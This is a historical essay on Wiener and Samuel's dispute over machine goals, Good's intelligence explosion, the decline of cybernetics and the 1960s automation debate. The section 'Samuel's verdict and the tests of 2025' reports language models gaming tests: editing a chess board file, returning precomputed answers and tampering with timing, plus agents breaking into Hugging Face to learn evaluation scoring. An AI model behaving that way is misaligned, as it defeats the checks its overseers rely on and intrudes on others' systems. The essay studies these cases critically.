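The claim that nothing comes out unless somebody has put it in can mean two things. It may mean that a program and its data determine what the machine does. This was true of Samuel's computer, but it is also true of a short program that calculates pi, whose author does not know the billionth digit. Or it may mean that the programmer has foreseen what the machine will do, which was false of Samuel's. Wiener argued in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it.

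Most of the danger Wiener described also remains under Samuel's account of intentions. The owner of the bottle factory specified maximum output, and keeping the furnaces running when sales were flat was a subsidiary intention derived from that. Every intention came from a person, and the owner still went bankrupt. The goal a person specifies can differ from the one they want, whether or not the machine has a will. Samuel refuted the comparison with slaves, which suggested a machine with wishes of its own, but not the argument about purposes, which he accepts in his remark about the thermostat.

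The thermostat makes the problem look easier than it is, though. A household can describe the temperature it wants with one number and check the result with a thermometer, but nobody can describe a good outcome to a war that way.

Their real disagreement was about whether human understanding would keep up with machines. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Gilbert Burck of Fortune magazine (1964) reported that Samuel expected programs that would change their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But Samuel thought people would stay in control, because they would have to show the machines how to do this and would need to understand still more themselves first.

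Samuel's own program is evidence against this. He did not know the right weights when he started, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point in the first 28 games. Some of the useful features had little to do with ordinary checkers lore, and he had found them more or less by accident. He had also tried and failed to define some ideas that experts seemed to use. The program improved even though he understood how to make it learn without understanding what it would learn.

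Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine built from a network of artificial nerve cells. In his 1959 paper he expected research on such networks to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but thought they were a long way off. He told Burck that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. In his reply to Wiener he added that if practical machines of this type appeared, people would have to examine the implications much more closely than he or Wiener had. Samuel's exception now covers the leading AI systems, which are neural networks. They are not copies of the brain, but their makers train them instead of writing out their rules.

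### Remedies in *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener died in March 1964, the year the book came out. Much of it repeats the 1960 argument, but he says more in it about what to do. Wiener argued that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress with their expectations and turning back if something looks wrong. This feedback passes through a person, and he warned that the chance of catastrophe rises sharply if engineers move it into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

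He was less impressed by fail-safe devices, which make equipment fail harmlessly. A designer can make a faulty pump empty itself instead of exploding because he knows that pumps can explode. The method does little against a danger that nobody has recognised. It also doesn't help when the equipment works perfectly but the goal is wrong, as in the bottle factory.

Wiener's most practical suggestion was about machine translation. He doubted that anyone could write complete rules for a good translation. One partial test was to have a second machine translate the result back into the original language to check whether the meaning had survived. But he put more hope in an expert human translator who would judge the machine's work and teach it by exercises, as a teacher instructs pupils. Language model developers now do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers.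 This avoids the need to write down the goal, but the machine then learns to satisfy the judge, who may be careless or easy to fool.

The book also suggests why people might hand dangerous decisions to machines. Some want to avoid responsibility, and a machine they do not fully understand looks objective. Wiener expected the official who pushed the button in an atomic war to soothe his conscience this way. He supported this only with analogies, such as the blank cartridges issued to some members of a firing squad. But the motive is plausible, and it explains how badly specified machines could gain power without seeking it.

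### The dispute in the press

Newspapers covered Wiener's 1959 lecture widely, and some presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM's experts assured readers that electronic brains would not take over the world. Both framed the dispute as being about rebellious machines, which suited Arthur Samuel because he had a good answer to the idea that machines would rebel.

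In February 1964 U.S. News & World Report published a several-page interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* Asked whether computers would get the upper hand, Wiener replied that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. If people ended up less clever than their machines, he said, it would be suicide and not assassination. He regarded robots taking over the earth as science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to the machine. He thought people were using computers intelligently in only 10 per cent of cases.

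On nuclear war, Wiener repeated his point about the rules for winning, and asked for systems that would show commanders what would happen if they pushed the button in various circumstances, and when not to push it. This division of work between machines and people was sensible and is consistent with Samuel's view that machines have no will. The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whether to halt computer technology. Fano said that a computer, like a knife, could be dangerous in irresponsible hands. His comparison covers misuse but leaves out the danger Wiener had just described, because a knife does not choose how to carry out an order.

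Burck's October 1964 article in Fortune was the longest of these treatments. It presented Samuel as a moderate, between those who thought that machines could never form concepts and optimists such as Herbert Simon. It did not mention Wiener, perhaps partly because Burck relied mainly on AI researchers, some of whom, including John McCarthy, preferred to keep their distance from Wiener.

Others made arguments close to Wiener's anyway. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Fortune that human activity serves many motives at once, whereas a computer works only on the problem assigned to it. He said this hardly matters in technical work but matters a great deal in military or moral decisions, where what counts as a good answer is much subtler. His point explains why the right goal is so hard to state. People who ask for a faster road also want to keep their houses and their view, and they may think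 to say so only when they see the plans.

Burck also discussed a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, two academics in Seattle, that people would let computers make decisions too complex for them and that operators would be unable to keep up with military systems. He called their case one-sided because it was based on supposition rather than experience, but he thought only fools would ignore it. He answered that any company that let a machine replace its judgement would lose out to competitors. This is a fair reply about bottle factories, since rivals can learn from the mistake if one goes bankrupt. But in nuclear war there might be no chance to learn from the first mistake, so the lack of experience that Burck held against the warning was part of the danger.

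### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, challenged Samuel's confidence most directly. In a 1959 lecture for IBM, Good argued that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He said this could lead to utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so it was important to give them the aim of serving people. In 1962 he took up the social implications of AI in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited. He described its contents in the subtitle as "partly-baked ideas", which gave officials little encouragement to act on them.

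Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

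Good's argument challenges the central assumption in Samuel's claim, that people would always have to understand more before machines could do more. Good described a stage at which the machines would supply the understanding. But his argument does not show how quickly this would happen. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them are finished within four years. But if the easy improvements come first and each redesign takes twice as long as the last, the fifth takes 32 years and there is no intelligence explosion.

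Good also said very little about how to make the machine docile, which is where Wiener's problem arises. He opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought somebody would more likely than not build one before 2000.

### Samuel's verdict and the tests of 2025

Samuel returned to the dispute long after Wiener's death. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a paper that Wiener had written around 1952. He praised it as level-headed, but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In Samuel's opinion, Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified, and computers had done a great deal of good.

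By 1981 there was some support for this in the case of factories, since the fully automatic factory had still not arrived. But almost nobody had yet given a learning machine authority over anything important, so there was little evidence about machine goals. Samuel's comment even contains a reason for concern. He explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain much simpler than the brain, and that chips with a million components had since made this expectation look doubtful. Samuel also quoted a line from the same early paper without noticing that it answered his own 1960 objection. The line put the danger in machines that embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in any independent will.

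Better evidence now exists. Researchers call it specification gaming when an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research tested for it by telling language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine much too strong for them, and letting them type commands on the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 45 of 122 attempts and won seven times that way. One method was to rewrite the file that recorded where the pieces stood. The researchers had not suggested hacking to o1-preview, though some older models tried it only after a hint.

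The evaluation group METR reported similar behaviour in ordinary technical work in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task it asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a set of software tasks, perhaps partly because o3 could not see how METR would score the software tasks. The rate therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and neither figure is an estimate of how often such models cheat in normal use.

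o1-preview's behavior is much closer to what Wiener expected from machines that learn than to Samuel's account, in which a machine derives its subsidiary intentions by following rules specified by the programmer. Nobody wrote a rule telling o1-preview to edit the file. The tendency came from training, and the model's makers had not chosen it. Samuel could still fairly point out that people had supplied the objective in both studies, and that an instruction to win at chess does not explicitly rule out tampering with the board.

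The results do not quite fit Wiener's fairy tales either. His genie grants a wish literally because it does not know what the person meant. But when METR asked o3 whether its cheating had followed the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. The model could apparently state the intended goal and still not pursue it. More careful wording will not fix that, because the fault lies in what training has rewarded.

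Both studies tested models that their makers have since replaced, and only a test score was at stake. The researchers found the cheating by examining what the models had done, mostly after the runs had finished, and they had no need to find it sooner. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had less time to respond in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into it, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scored.

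## How cybernetics lost its scientific standing, 1955 to 1975

When Wiener died in 1964, his argument about machine goals was still unresolved, but scientists were losing interest in the field he had founded. The fullest account is Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age* (2015). Wiener's *Cybernetics* had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, according to Stephan's review of Kline's book, and in the 1950s foundations favored grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics. By the late 1960s, few people still hoped that the field would unite the physical and social sciences.

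Kline, his reviewers and the people involved have suggested several reasons why cybernetics lost its standing. AI researchers cut themselves off from it, it spread over too many subjects, military money went elsewhere, other fields took its useful ideas, and science fiction and the counterculture made it look unserious. Wiener had also weakened his own position before any of this happened.

### Wiener's refusal and his quarrel

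In January 1947 the Atlantic Monthly printed a letter in which Wiener refused to give an engineer at an aircraft company a copy of one of his wartime reports, because the engineer wanted it for work on guided missiles. Wiener added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of militarists. That month he also withdrew from a conference on large calculating machines at Harvard because the Navy was a sponsor.

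After the refusal, Wiener kept his professorship, and President Johnson gave him the National Medal of Science two months before he died, but he lost influence over computing. The armed forces paid for much of the early American work on computers. Because Wiener would not take their money, he had no large project to run and few young researchers who depended on him. He also had no sponsor to please when he wrote about machines that might start a nuclear war.

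Wiener's break with Warren McCulloch probably did more harm. McCulloch chaired the Macy conferences from the first, in March 1946. The American Society for Cybernetics lists Wiener, Pitts, Bigelow, Rosenblueth and von Neumann among the conferences' core group of 21. McCulloch also knew most of the leading British cyberneticians, several of them as close friends. Around the time he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1952, Wiener abruptly cut off all contact with him, Pitts and their younger colleagues. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, in their biography *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005), blame a false accusation about the group's behaviour towards Wiener's daughter, which they trace to his wife. They rely heavily on interviews from decades later, so the cause is less certain than the break.

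The quarrel had nothing to do with science, but because of it Wiener stopped talking to some of the people best placed to develop the learning machines he worried about. McCulloch's group studied networks of nerve cells, and Samuel later conceded that machines built from such networks might be an exception to his reply to Wiener.

### The naming of artificial intelligence

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research on what he called artificial intelligence. Much later, in a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had chosen the name partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought the field's concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. In a draft of the review, McCarthy (1988)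 added that some of the AI pioneers had carefully avoided the word "cybernetics" to keep the distinction clear.

McCarthy wrote this 33 years after the event, and elsewhere he gave a different reason. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled editing a collection of papers called *Automata Studies* with Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. Shannon wanted a modest title, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. He therefore chose a bold name for the summer project, to "nail the flag to the mast". He gave the same reason in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), and he didn't mention cybernetics either time. Both reasons may be true, since he never said that escaping cybernetics was the only one. But his memory was not exact, as he recalled asking the foundation for $15,000 when the proposal's budget was $13,500.

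Documents from the time support part of his story. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) did not mention Wiener or cybernetics. Yet many of its topics were cybernetic. One of the seven was networks of nerve cells, for which it credited Pitts and McCulloch, among others. Minsky planned to study machines that learn to seek goals by trial and error, and Shannon was interested in information flowing around closed loops.

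Several people associated with cybernetics attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence, but Wiener did not. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* draws on the notes of Ray Solomonoff, one of three people who stayed for the whole summer. When McCarthy and Shannon discussed possible participants with the Rockefeller Foundation in June 1955, they suggested the British cybernetician Ross Ashby. Ashby came the next year, as did McCulloch and Wiener's wartime partner Bigelow. One participant listed Wiener 30th of 32 people who had attended, were interested or might have been invited.

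These records suggest that McCarthy wanted to avoid Wiener more than he wanted to avoid cyberneticians, though they can't confirm his motive. The quarrel is another possible explanation, because organisers who wanted McCulloch could hardly expect Wiener to join him. Minsky told McCarthy that he disagreed with Wiener's ideas and so had not been influenced by him, but he acknowledged a debt to McCulloch and Pitts. Kline, who studied the conference's origins in unpublished archives, describes the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s as complex. People had also thought of early computers as cybernetic brains, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM, so a clean break with cybernetics was hardly possible.

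The Dartmouth researchers also had a scientific reason to leave cybernetics. On 23 July 1956 Ashby told them about his homeostat, a machine with four connected units, each with a magnetic needle. If a needle swung to its limit, the machine changed some of its own connections and tried again, until every needle settled in the middle. His listeners noted that the homeostat did not remember its solutions, so if it learned to handle one disturbance and then a second, relearning the first took as long as before. They also noted that the time it needed rose exponentially with the number of units. If each unit has 25 possible settings, four units have 390,625 combinations and five have nearly 10 million.

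McCarthy and Ashby agreed that the main problem was how to search through so many possibilities, but Ray Solomonoff noted that Ashby had fewer ideas about how to speed up the search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought results from a program that could prove theorems in logic. A young researcher comparing the two approaches had good reason to choose programming computers. By 1961 the approaches were rivals, and Mitchell uses that contrast in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* to introduce Minsky's survey of AI from that year.

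### Shannon's "The Bandwagon"

Shannon was best known for information theory, which measures how much uncertainty a message removes, whatever the message means. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information, whether it decides who kicks off a football match or who goes to prison. By the mid-1950s people were applying the theory to many subjects, including birdsong. In 1955 the chairman of a group of radio engineers asked whether its members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

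Shannon answered in 1956 with "The Bandwagon", an editorial of fewer than 600 words. *TMI*, a chapter of a biography of Shannon, quotes most of it. He wrote that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He warned that the theory's prosperity could collapse overnight once people realised that a few exciting words such as "entropy" would not solve everyone's problems. He expected many of the ideas to prove useful in other subjects, but only after slow work testing hypotheses by experiment.

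Shannon was criticising the use of his own theory and mentioned cybernetics only as one of the fashionable fields near it, but his criticism fits cybernetics at least as well. Stephan writes that by 1964 many people could see that the term was overused, and that attempts to apply the ideas had often disappointed, especially in biology and sociology. Wiener had never encouraged the social scientists. David Auerbach notes in Issues in Science and Technology that Kline found a 1954 letter in which Wiener bluntly dismissed economic work by Simon and Charles Holt. Simon was interested in cybernetics at the time and soon became a leader of the rival school.

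Overuse cannot fully explain why cybernetics lost its standing, because information theory was also overused and kept its own. Auerbach argues that information theory lasted because it was a technical framework, while the legacy of cybernetics was not tied to any particular equations. This is only partly right, because Wiener's work on prediction and filtering was full of equations. Engineers kept using them under the names of control theory and signal processing, so the work still called cybernetics was mostly the less mathematical part.

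### Useful ideas under other names

According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Kline suggests that cybernetics suffered partly from its own success, because words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into everyday speech. After the 1950s, engineers applied feedback theory to increasingly complex systems but largely stopped calling it cybernetics. Few American universities set up programmes in the subject, and most of those closed when their founders retired or died.

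Many of the founders of cybernetics died in this period: von Neumann in 1957, Wiener in 1964, McCulloch and Pitts in 1969, Rosenblueth in 1970 and Ashby in 1972. According to Auerbach's summary of Kline, these deaths contributed more to the decline than any concerted change of direction, because they left the field to a younger generation with less sympathy for it. This account makes the decline sound less deliberate than McCarthy's recollections do, but the two are compatible. The younger generation had less sympathy partly because many of its most ambitious members had already joined AI.

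Some writers dispute how much Kline's story is one of decline. Auerbach thinks Kline understates how common cybernetic ideas have become in machine learning and robotics. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), a history of the British cyberneticians, Andrew Pickering treats their position on the edge of the universities as typical of the field and finds much to admire in their stranger projects. Both objections are mainly about the value of what survived, and they give little reason to doubt that cybernetics lost its authority among American scientists.

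The ideas survived in other fields, which could adopt Wiener's techniques without his warnings. An engineer who designs an autopilot needs the mathematics of feedback to keep the aircraft from swinging up and down. She has little use for the lesson of *The Monkey's Paw*, because the height she wants is a number that an altimeter can measure.

### Military money

McCarthy credited much of AI's growth to the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who sat on an Air Force advisory board, argued that the military was building large command systems without supporting the basic science behind them. ARPA offered to create an office with a budget for this research if he would run it, and he and his successors considered AI relevant to that work. McCarthy wrote that ARPA hardly consulted the scientific establishment. He thought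 AI would have developed much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and other established scientists.

Grants soon far exceeded the $7,500 the Rockefeller Foundation had provided for the Dartmouth summer. In 1963 ARPA gave more than $2 million to the MIT computing project run by Robert Fano, which included Minsky's AI group.

But this money cannot have caused the split, because the AI researchers had chosen their name and methods years earlier. Licklider was not hostile to cybernetics either. He had attended a Macy conference, where he ended a heated argument about the meaning of "digital" by saying that the participants would use the words as best they could.

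The military also kept funding some cybernetics. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask still had US Air Force support in 1966, when he and his colleagues reported on models of how people learn a skill (Pask et al., 1966). Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, the main American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s, also relied heavily on military grants. It closed in the mid-1970s, after Congress had restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose. The restriction hurt AI as well, but AI had larger laboratories by then, and McCarthy was willing to defend military funding during the protests against the Vietnam War. Funding explains how AI became so much larger than cybernetics much better than it explains why AI researchers had turned away from cybernetics.

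### The Soviet Union and the CIA

Soviet writers condemned cybernetics in the early 1950s as a bourgeois science. The authorities changed their minds after Stalin's death, and by 1961 the Communist Party was promoting it as a tool for running the economy. This alarmed some American officials, including Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, who warned in October 1962 that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics could give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage. The CIA organised the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, partly in response. Auerbach describes this as fear of a "cybernetics gap" and finds it ironic given Wiener's pacifism.

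Cybernetics was gaining credibility with intelligence officials while it lost credibility with computer scientists. The officials' interest did not draw attention to Wiener's warnings, because they wanted to know whether feedback and computers would make Soviet factories more productive. There is little sign that Soviet approval turned Western scientists against the field. McCarthy was frank about his reasons for avoiding cybernetics, and he did not mention the Soviet Union.

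### Science fiction and the counterculture

Cybernetics' association with science fiction and the counterculture damaged its reputation among some scholars, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. L. Ron Hubbard drew on it for Scientology. In a 1967 poem, Richard Brautigan imagined a cybernetic meadow where mammals and computers lived together in harmony, and Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* introduced cybernetic ideas to readers who wanted to live in communes. These associations also won cybernetics admirers outside universities, and Thomas Rid's *Rise of the Machines* (2016) traces its influence through Brand and others into Silicon Valley.

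The counterculture came too late to have started the decline of cybernetics. AI had its own name by 1955, and engineers were dropping the word "cybernetics" well before Brautigan wrote his poem. Cybernetics was linked to science fiction early enough for that to have hurt it, but AI had the same link. Ray Solomonoff had been president of the science fiction club at the University of Chicago, and Minsky still recommended him to the other Dartmouth organisers as a "best buy". At most, the hippies and Scientologists gave later scientists another excuse not to read Wiener.

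### What became of the warning about machine goals

None of these explanations includes evidence against the machine-goal warning. A researcher might think the homeostat was a dead end, dislike arguing with Wiener and find Hubbard ridiculous without learning anything about whether people can tell a machine exactly what they want. Samuel's refutation addressed the argument but did not rebut its point about purposes. The best-known mathematical attack on the cybernetic tradition, *Perceptrons* (1969) by Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved limits on what simple neural networks can compute and did not address the goals that people give them.

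The warning was left with few people to repeat it, though it had not been refuted. Control engineers mostly worked with goals they could measure. The remaining American cyberneticians increasingly turned to "second-order" cybernetics, a more qualitative subject that treats the observer as part of the system. I. J. Good was still interested in how machines might escape human control, but he was a statistician with no AI laboratory of his own.

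The AI researchers had chosen problems in which Wiener's difficulty hardly arises. In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues called a problem well defined if a machine could test whether a proposed answer was valid. Proving a theorem is such a problem. A machine can check whether each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones, so a program cannot pass the test with a proof that its users would reject. Wiener worried about cases such as war, where nobody has a test like this for a good outcome.

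The proposal did include more ambitious aims, such as building machines that would improve themselves. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of its four authors, wanted a machine to show originality instead of following its rules slavishly. The proposal did not discuss how people would control such a machine. This was understandable in 1955, when the best programs could barely play checkers and could not hurt anyone. But the programs' weakness was only a reason to postpone the question, and the researchers who postponed it went on to train the next generation.

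The job-loss warning depended much less on the reputation of cybernetics, because unions and economists could debate it with employment figures. New supporters also took it up quickly, and four days after Wiener's death a group of academics and activists sent it to President Johnson in the Triple Revolution memorandum.

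## The claim that computers were ending work, and its critics, 1962 to 1966

The Triple Revolution memorandum turned Wiener's warning about job losses into a political programme. Its signatories agreed with him that machines would take over routine judgement, and concluded that the government should guarantee everyone an income, with or without a job. The American social psychologist Donald Michael had supplied the vocabulary in 1962, and the economist Robert Theobald had supplied the main proposal in 1963.

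### Michael and Theobald

The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research centre in Santa Barbara, California, published Michael's report *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* in January 1962. People usually said "automation" for machines that sense and move things, and "computers" for machines that calculate and decide. Michael wanted one word for both, so he made "cybernation" out of Wiener's "cybernetics". Together, the two kinds of machine threaten more kinds of work. An automatic lathe replaces a machinist, but a lathe controlled by a computer may also replace the clerk who schedules the work and the manager who supervises the clerk.

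Wiener had thought that skilled administrators might keep their jobs, but Michael counted middle managers among the people at risk, along with factory workers, service staff and untrained teenagers. He saw weaknesses in the usual remedies, such as retraining and shorter hours, and worried that citizens would be unable to judge decisions that officials had reached with computers. His report was a pamphlet for general readers and relied more on examples than on national statistics, which left it open to criticism later.

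Theobald, a British economist who worked as a consultant in New York, argued in *Free Men and Free Markets* (1963) that economists still treated scarcity as the main problem when machines had nearly solved it. He reasoned that if factories could produce plenty while employing few people, a society that distributed income through jobs would have both unsold goods and poor people. He proposed that the government guarantee $1,000 a year to each adult and $600 to each child. A couple with two children would get $3,200, slightly more than the $3,000 that the president's economic advisers soon adopted as the poverty line for a family.

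Robert Heilbroner, an economist and popular historian of economics, made fun of the plan. Theobald (1966) reminded him that he had called it "a cute idea" in 1963. Heilbroner nevertheless signed the memorandum in 1964.

### The memorandum's case

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent the memorandum to President Johnson on 22 March with a covering letter signed by 26 people. They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (who agreed broadly but not entirely), Michael Harrington, whose book *The Other America* had drawn attention to poverty, the student activist Tom Hayden, and James Boggs, a car worker from Detroit. W. H. Ferry, a vice-president at the centre that had published Donald Michael's report, also signed, but Michael himself did not.

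The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons that could destroy civilisation but not win a war, and the worldwide demand for human rights. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation. The committee argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines made almost unlimited production possible with less and less labour. But Americans got the right to consume mainly by holding a job. People who lost their jobs could buy little, so factories didn't make the goods these people needed, and other workers lost their jobs in turn. Reuther had made much the same point when he asked how Ford would sell cars to its machines.

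The committee also gave a structural explanation, that machines were gaining abilities faster than many people could keep up with. It needed this explanation to reject tax cuts and other remedies for weak demand, but had much less evidence for it than for the shortage of spending. It cited a remark by Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, that new machines had skills equivalent on average to a high school diploma, a comparison nobody can measure.

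The best evidence that something new had begun was output per man-hour, which rose by an average of more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, compared with about 3 per cent since the war. But those three years can't show that the trend had changed, because they started at the bottom of a recession, which ended in February 1961. Output per man-hour usually climbs quickly early in a recovery, because companies get more work out of the staff they kept through the slump.

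Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent so far in the 1960s, and the committee argued that the official rate hid much of the problem. In 1962 nearly 4 per cent of the labour force had looked for full-time work and found only part-time jobs. The committee was right that the official count left out people who had given up looking, but it didn't explain its estimate that more than 8 million people without work wanted it, twice the official figure of 4 million. People also give up looking when low spending reduces the number of jobs, so even an exact count of them would not have shown that machines were to blame.

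The committee added that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 through its own efforts. Ben Seligman, a union research director who had signed the memorandum, broke down the new jobs of almost the same period in Commentary. Governments had directly provided 46 per cent, their purchases from companies 19 per cent, non-profit institutions 16 per cent and part-time private work 14 per cent. Only 5 per cent were full-time jobs that industry had created by itself. These figures show how heavily job growth depended on public money, but they are weak evidence about automation, because companies still had to hire people to fill government orders, such as missiles for the Air Force.

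A more relevant figure was the price of machines, which the committee said could be as little as a third of the annual wages of the worker replaced, even for a durable machine. At that price, a machine that replaced a worker earning $6,000 a year would cost $2,000 and pay for itself in four months. Ford's devices in 1948 had cost about a year's pay for each job they eliminated. But the committee's figure was for the cheapest case, and it didn't say how common such machines were.

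The committee's estimates of the spending needed were more modest than its language. It thought that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. The second amount was 7 to 10 per cent of national output, which was then about $600 billion. A gap of that size is serious, but ordinary policy might well close it. The committee wrote as though ordinary policy had already failed, less than a month after Johnson signed a large tax cut.

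Seligman expected the tax cut to do little for displaced miners, meat packers and car workers, and compared it to lighting a match in Antarctica. When the car maker Studebaker closed its factory in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963, it gave one week's notice to 7,000 people, more than 7 per cent of the city's workforce. Federal retraining helped few people. Seligman reported that of the 65,000 unemployed people who enrolled nationwide in 1963, 27,500 received training and 17,000 put it to use. He was right that a prosperous economy could leave such people out of work for years. That is a good argument for helping them, whether they lost their jobs to automation or because customers preferred other cars.

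### Civil rights and a right to an income

The March on Washington in August 1963 demanded jobs as well as freedom. The committee argued that black Americans were trying to enter a system of work and wages that was disappearing even for privileged whites, and it called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax". About 30 per cent of black teenagers in the labour force were unemployed, twice the rate for all teenagers. Bayard Rustin, who had organised the march, was on the printed list of signers.

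The committee itself wrote that black unemployment was regularly more than twice white unemployment, whatever people's occupation, education, age or sex. If machines had caused the difference by eliminating unskilled jobs, it should have been much smaller between black and white workers with the same occupation and schooling. The large difference between similar workers suggests another cause, discrimination. Automation could still have added to the difference, since black workers often had less seniority in the factories that were cutting jobs.

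The committee's main demand was that society commit to providing every individual and family with "an adequate income as a matter of right". This income would replace unemployment insurance, relief and other welfare payments. The committee did not name an amount or estimate the cost, although Theobald had suggested figures in his book.

For the transition, the committee proposed training another 100,000 teachers a year, building as many as a million low-cost homes a year, adding new public transport, and spending at least $2 billion a year on public works. The government would also use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of cybernation. The committee estimated that $2 billion of public works would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, which was at most a twentieth of the number it thought were missing.

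Theobald and Boggs dissented from the public works proposals in a footnote. They expected machines to fill any new conventional jobs, so they thought public works suited the old economy of scarcity. They followed the argument more consistently than the other signers did. If machines were about to replace most workers cheaply, they would soon replace the people building dams too. The majority partly conceded this by writing that it would be deceptive to present public investment as likely to produce full employment.

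Lee White, a White House lawyer, replied on 6 April. He thanked Ferry, listed what the president was doing about poverty and defence cuts, and mentioned that Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised to consider the memorandum thoughtfully but did not mention the guaranteed income. Nothing on his list was a response to the committee, whose covering letter had already praised the planned commission.

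The warning had more credibility elsewhere in the government. Wirtz had said that technology and a growing population threatened to create "a human slag heap" of people permanently excluded from economic life. But the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which attributed unemployment to weak demand, had more influence over taxes and spending. *To get the whole world out of bed*, a hostile essay in the conservative journal Modern Age, reported that more than 500 newspapers and magazines had covered the memorandum.

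Much of the coverage then turned against the warning. In January 1965, Look, Fortune and The New York Times published cheerful articles about the new technology within a few days of each other. Dissent, whose editor Irving Howe had signed the warning, complained of a "counterattack" in its *Notebook* and found the timing and similar tone curious. A simpler explanation than co-ordination is that unemployment had begun to fall.

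### Bell's three propositions

Daniel Bell, a sociologist at Columbia University and by then a member of the Automation Commission, wrote the most careful reply in the general press, "The Bogey of Automation", published in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He objected to arguing from spectacular examples and wanted to look at the economy as a whole. He divided the committee's case into three claims: that cybernation was a radical break from earlier mechanisation, that technological change was accelerating, and that high unemployment was the visible result.

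Bell called the first proposition false. Charles Silberman of Fortune had found that ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process. Bell also cited a Labor Department study of 36 industries that made up almost half of civilian employment. By his count, 16 were unlikely to have a use for computers in the next decade, six would use them only in offices, and 14 might use them to control production. Eight of those 14, including oil refining, were already highly mechanised.

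This was strong evidence against the committee's claim that a new era had begun. It was weaker evidence about what would happen later, because the study covered only the next ten years and its writers could count only the uses they foresaw.

Bell thought that nobody could prove the second proposition, since economists had no direct measure of technological change. He used output per man-hour as the only consistent substitute. Its growth had risen from 2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1947 to 3 per cent since, but the fastest growth was on farms, at 5.7 per cent a year from 1947 to 1959. In manufacturing, where automation should have mattered most, the post-war average was only 2.5 per cent.

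Bell explained the farm figure by saying that surplus workers had left for better-paid factory jobs. If ten people leave a farm that hardly needed them, the harvest stays about the same and output per man-hour jumps. But tractors and mechanical cotton pickers had also driven people off the land, including many black families in the South, so machines had harmed some workers more than Bell's account suggests. Those machines did not need computers, though, so they do not support the claim that cybernation was something new.

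Bell did not discuss the committee's figure for 1961 to 1963. Leon Keyserling, formerly President Truman's chief economic adviser, noticed this weakness. In a letter to The New York Review of Books that November, he agreed that automation did not rule out full employment, but thought the faster productivity growth of the most recent years was more relevant than long averages and expected it to continue or accelerate.

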